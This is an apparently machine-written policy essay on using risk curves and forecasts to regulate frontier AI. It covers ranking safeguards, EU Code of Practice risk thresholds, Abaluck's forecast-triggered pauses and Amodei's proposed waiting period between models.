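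People who refuse to use numbers still have to judge risk. A government that spends nothing on a safeguard is acting as if the risk were too low to justify the cost, but without a number, its critics can't see or dispute the level of risk it has in mind.

Numbers can also give a false impression of accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor describe experts turning vague fears into precise figures, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Some specialists at the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper worried similarly about very detailed models, whose results can swing widely when a poorly supported assumption changes.

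The two sides are closer than they first appear, since Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain their methods and evidence, and forecasters can do that by showing a model's inputs. They still disagree about whether a government should act on the result when an important input is a guess. In Righetti's model of bioterrorism, for instance, the number of people who would attempt an attack matters more than anything a trial can measure. Whether a government should act depends partly on the decision, because some decisions don't require the uncertain inputs.

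### Ranking safeguards

Suppose one safeguard would cut attackers' chance of success by 40%, another would cut it by 25%, and both cost the same. The first is better whether attacks would otherwise cause $1 million or $1 billion of damage, because both percentages apply to the same total. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that the same intervention may be best under rival models that give very different figures for yearly damage.

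This stops working when the safeguards' costs differ. If the first safeguard costs $2 million a year and the second $1 million, neither is worth buying when expected damage is below $4 million. The second is better between $4 million and about $6.7 million, and the first is better above that. Ranking safeguards also requires more information when they address different harms. Someone choosing between screening orders for synthetic DNA and paying for better network defence has to know how the risk from pandemics compares with the risk from hacking.

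### Setting a threshold

Setting a risk threshold requires absolute values, because the threshold is the level of capability at which the curve crosses the limit on risk. If the curve is too high or too low, the threshold will be at the wrong level of capability, and the slope determines how far off it is. Suppose the true risk might be ten times the estimate. If risk doubles each time AI systems' time horizon doubles, the threshold could be 3.3 doublings too late, or about a year if the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If risk rises tenfold with each doubling, the threshold could be only one doubling too late. A steeper curve makes the threshold easier to place but leaves less time to react.

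Some thresholds need only a ratio. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* quotes one from the AI company Magic. A model crosses it by making new zero-days at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to find. An experiment could check that without anyone knowing the total damage from hacking. But a ratio doesn't show whether the resulting risk is acceptable.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories that develop the most advanced models commit to modelling and estimating each "systemic risk", or large-scale risk, that a model creates. They also commit to setting criteria for acceptable risk and using them to decide whether to go ahead. CSET explains that estimating a risk means assessing its probability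 and severity. On a graph of risk against capabilities, the company would mark a point for its model and draw a horizontal line that the point must stay below.

The Code leaves the company a lot of freedom in doing so. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the chapter that contains these duties, calls for methods that are at least state of the art unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk. Jackson and colleagues note that the Code doesn't define the state of the art for risk modelling and that experts haven't agreed on it. The Code also lets companies express their estimates in words. If a company did set a limit of $10 billion in yearly damage, a model at level 3 in the table of medians and means would pass on its median of $4 billion and fail on its mean of $12.3 billion, so a regulator would need to know which one the company had used.

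Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing a threshold may require cautious, upper-bound estimates of risk. Most current risk models cover only some of the ways harm could happen, so their results are closer to lower bounds. These estimates may be good enough for finding the weak points in an attack but not for declaring an AI system safe.

### Forecasts as a trigger

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes that regulators act on forecasts instead of waiting for a model to show a dangerous capability. A public agency, or a body working for it, would run several AI forecasters with access to every leading company's code, training runs and research notes. The forecasters would estimate the chance of particular disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. If the headline figure crossed a limit, development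 of the most advanced models would stop until the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low for a fixed period.

The forecasters would assume that research continues as planned. Otherwise they might forecast a low risk only because they expected the regulator to step in, and the regulator would then see no reason to do so. Each question would be as precise as a betting contract. One of Abaluck's examples asks whether an AI-assisted biological incident will kill at least a million people by June 2029 if OpenAI releases a hypothetical GPT-7 without enhanced safeguards.

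This plan relies on absolute values more than any other use of a risk curve. Abaluck says that a 10% chance of extinction within a year would clearly justify immediate action, but leaves the limit itself for separate study. The result also depends on how the plan combines several risks. One option he mentions is to use the largest, but then ten independent disasters with a 5% chance each would not trigger a 10% limit, even though the chance of at least one would be about 40%.

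Abaluck would not start until the AI forecasters had performed well against people on more frequent events, such as release dates and benchmark scores. That is a sensible minimum, but Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to relying on track records still applies. Abaluck also recognizes that a high conditional forecast shows that some action is needed, but not which action would help.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says that limiting AI companies according to the risk they create would be ideal if done well. Companies would benefit from using safer methods, even much less efficient ones, and could move faster when they had strong evidence of safety. But assessing risk is subjective, so a malicious or incompetent government could do more damage with this approach than with simpler limits.

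### Choosing when to slow down

A waiting period is a simpler limit. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk from building AI depends on what people do, and rejects comparing it to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He wants a law to include a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors. After developing a much more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he recommends 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic will start with 14.

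In the notation R(*c*, *z*), the wait holds back *c* to give people time to improve *z*. The rule requires only a way to tell when a new model is much more capable than the last, not an estimate of the risk. Believing that the extra time would make the next model safer is enough to support some delay, but far from enough to choose between 14 days, 90 days and several years.

The delay in reaching dangerous capabilities differs from the length of the waiting period. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that waiting 60 days after each model would delay superintelligence by about four months, and waiting 14 days would delay it by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that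 a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Both results come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they are not independent.

Suppose each extra year of safety work halves the risk. A delay of 126 days would cut it by 21%, and a delay of 37 days by 7%. These percentages show that the longer delay is safer. But the longer delay removes about 2 percentage points if the risk is 10%, and only 0.02 points if it is 0.1%. A government needs some idea of the curve's height to judge whether the reduction is worth four months without AI's benefits.

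The shape of the curve also affects whether slowing down helps. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who doesn't know where the edge is and should stop rather than slow down. This analogy fits the views of the five specialists who expect a sudden jump in risk but disagree about where. If they are right, slower development helps only if somebody uses the time to find out where the jump is or to build protections against it. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei says this helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. That is some evidence that a company can use a delay productively, although it doesn't show how much safer the next model will be.

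Waiting may not reduce risk. If only one careful company waits, a less careful rival may take the lead. A law could prevent this among American companies but not between countries. Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.
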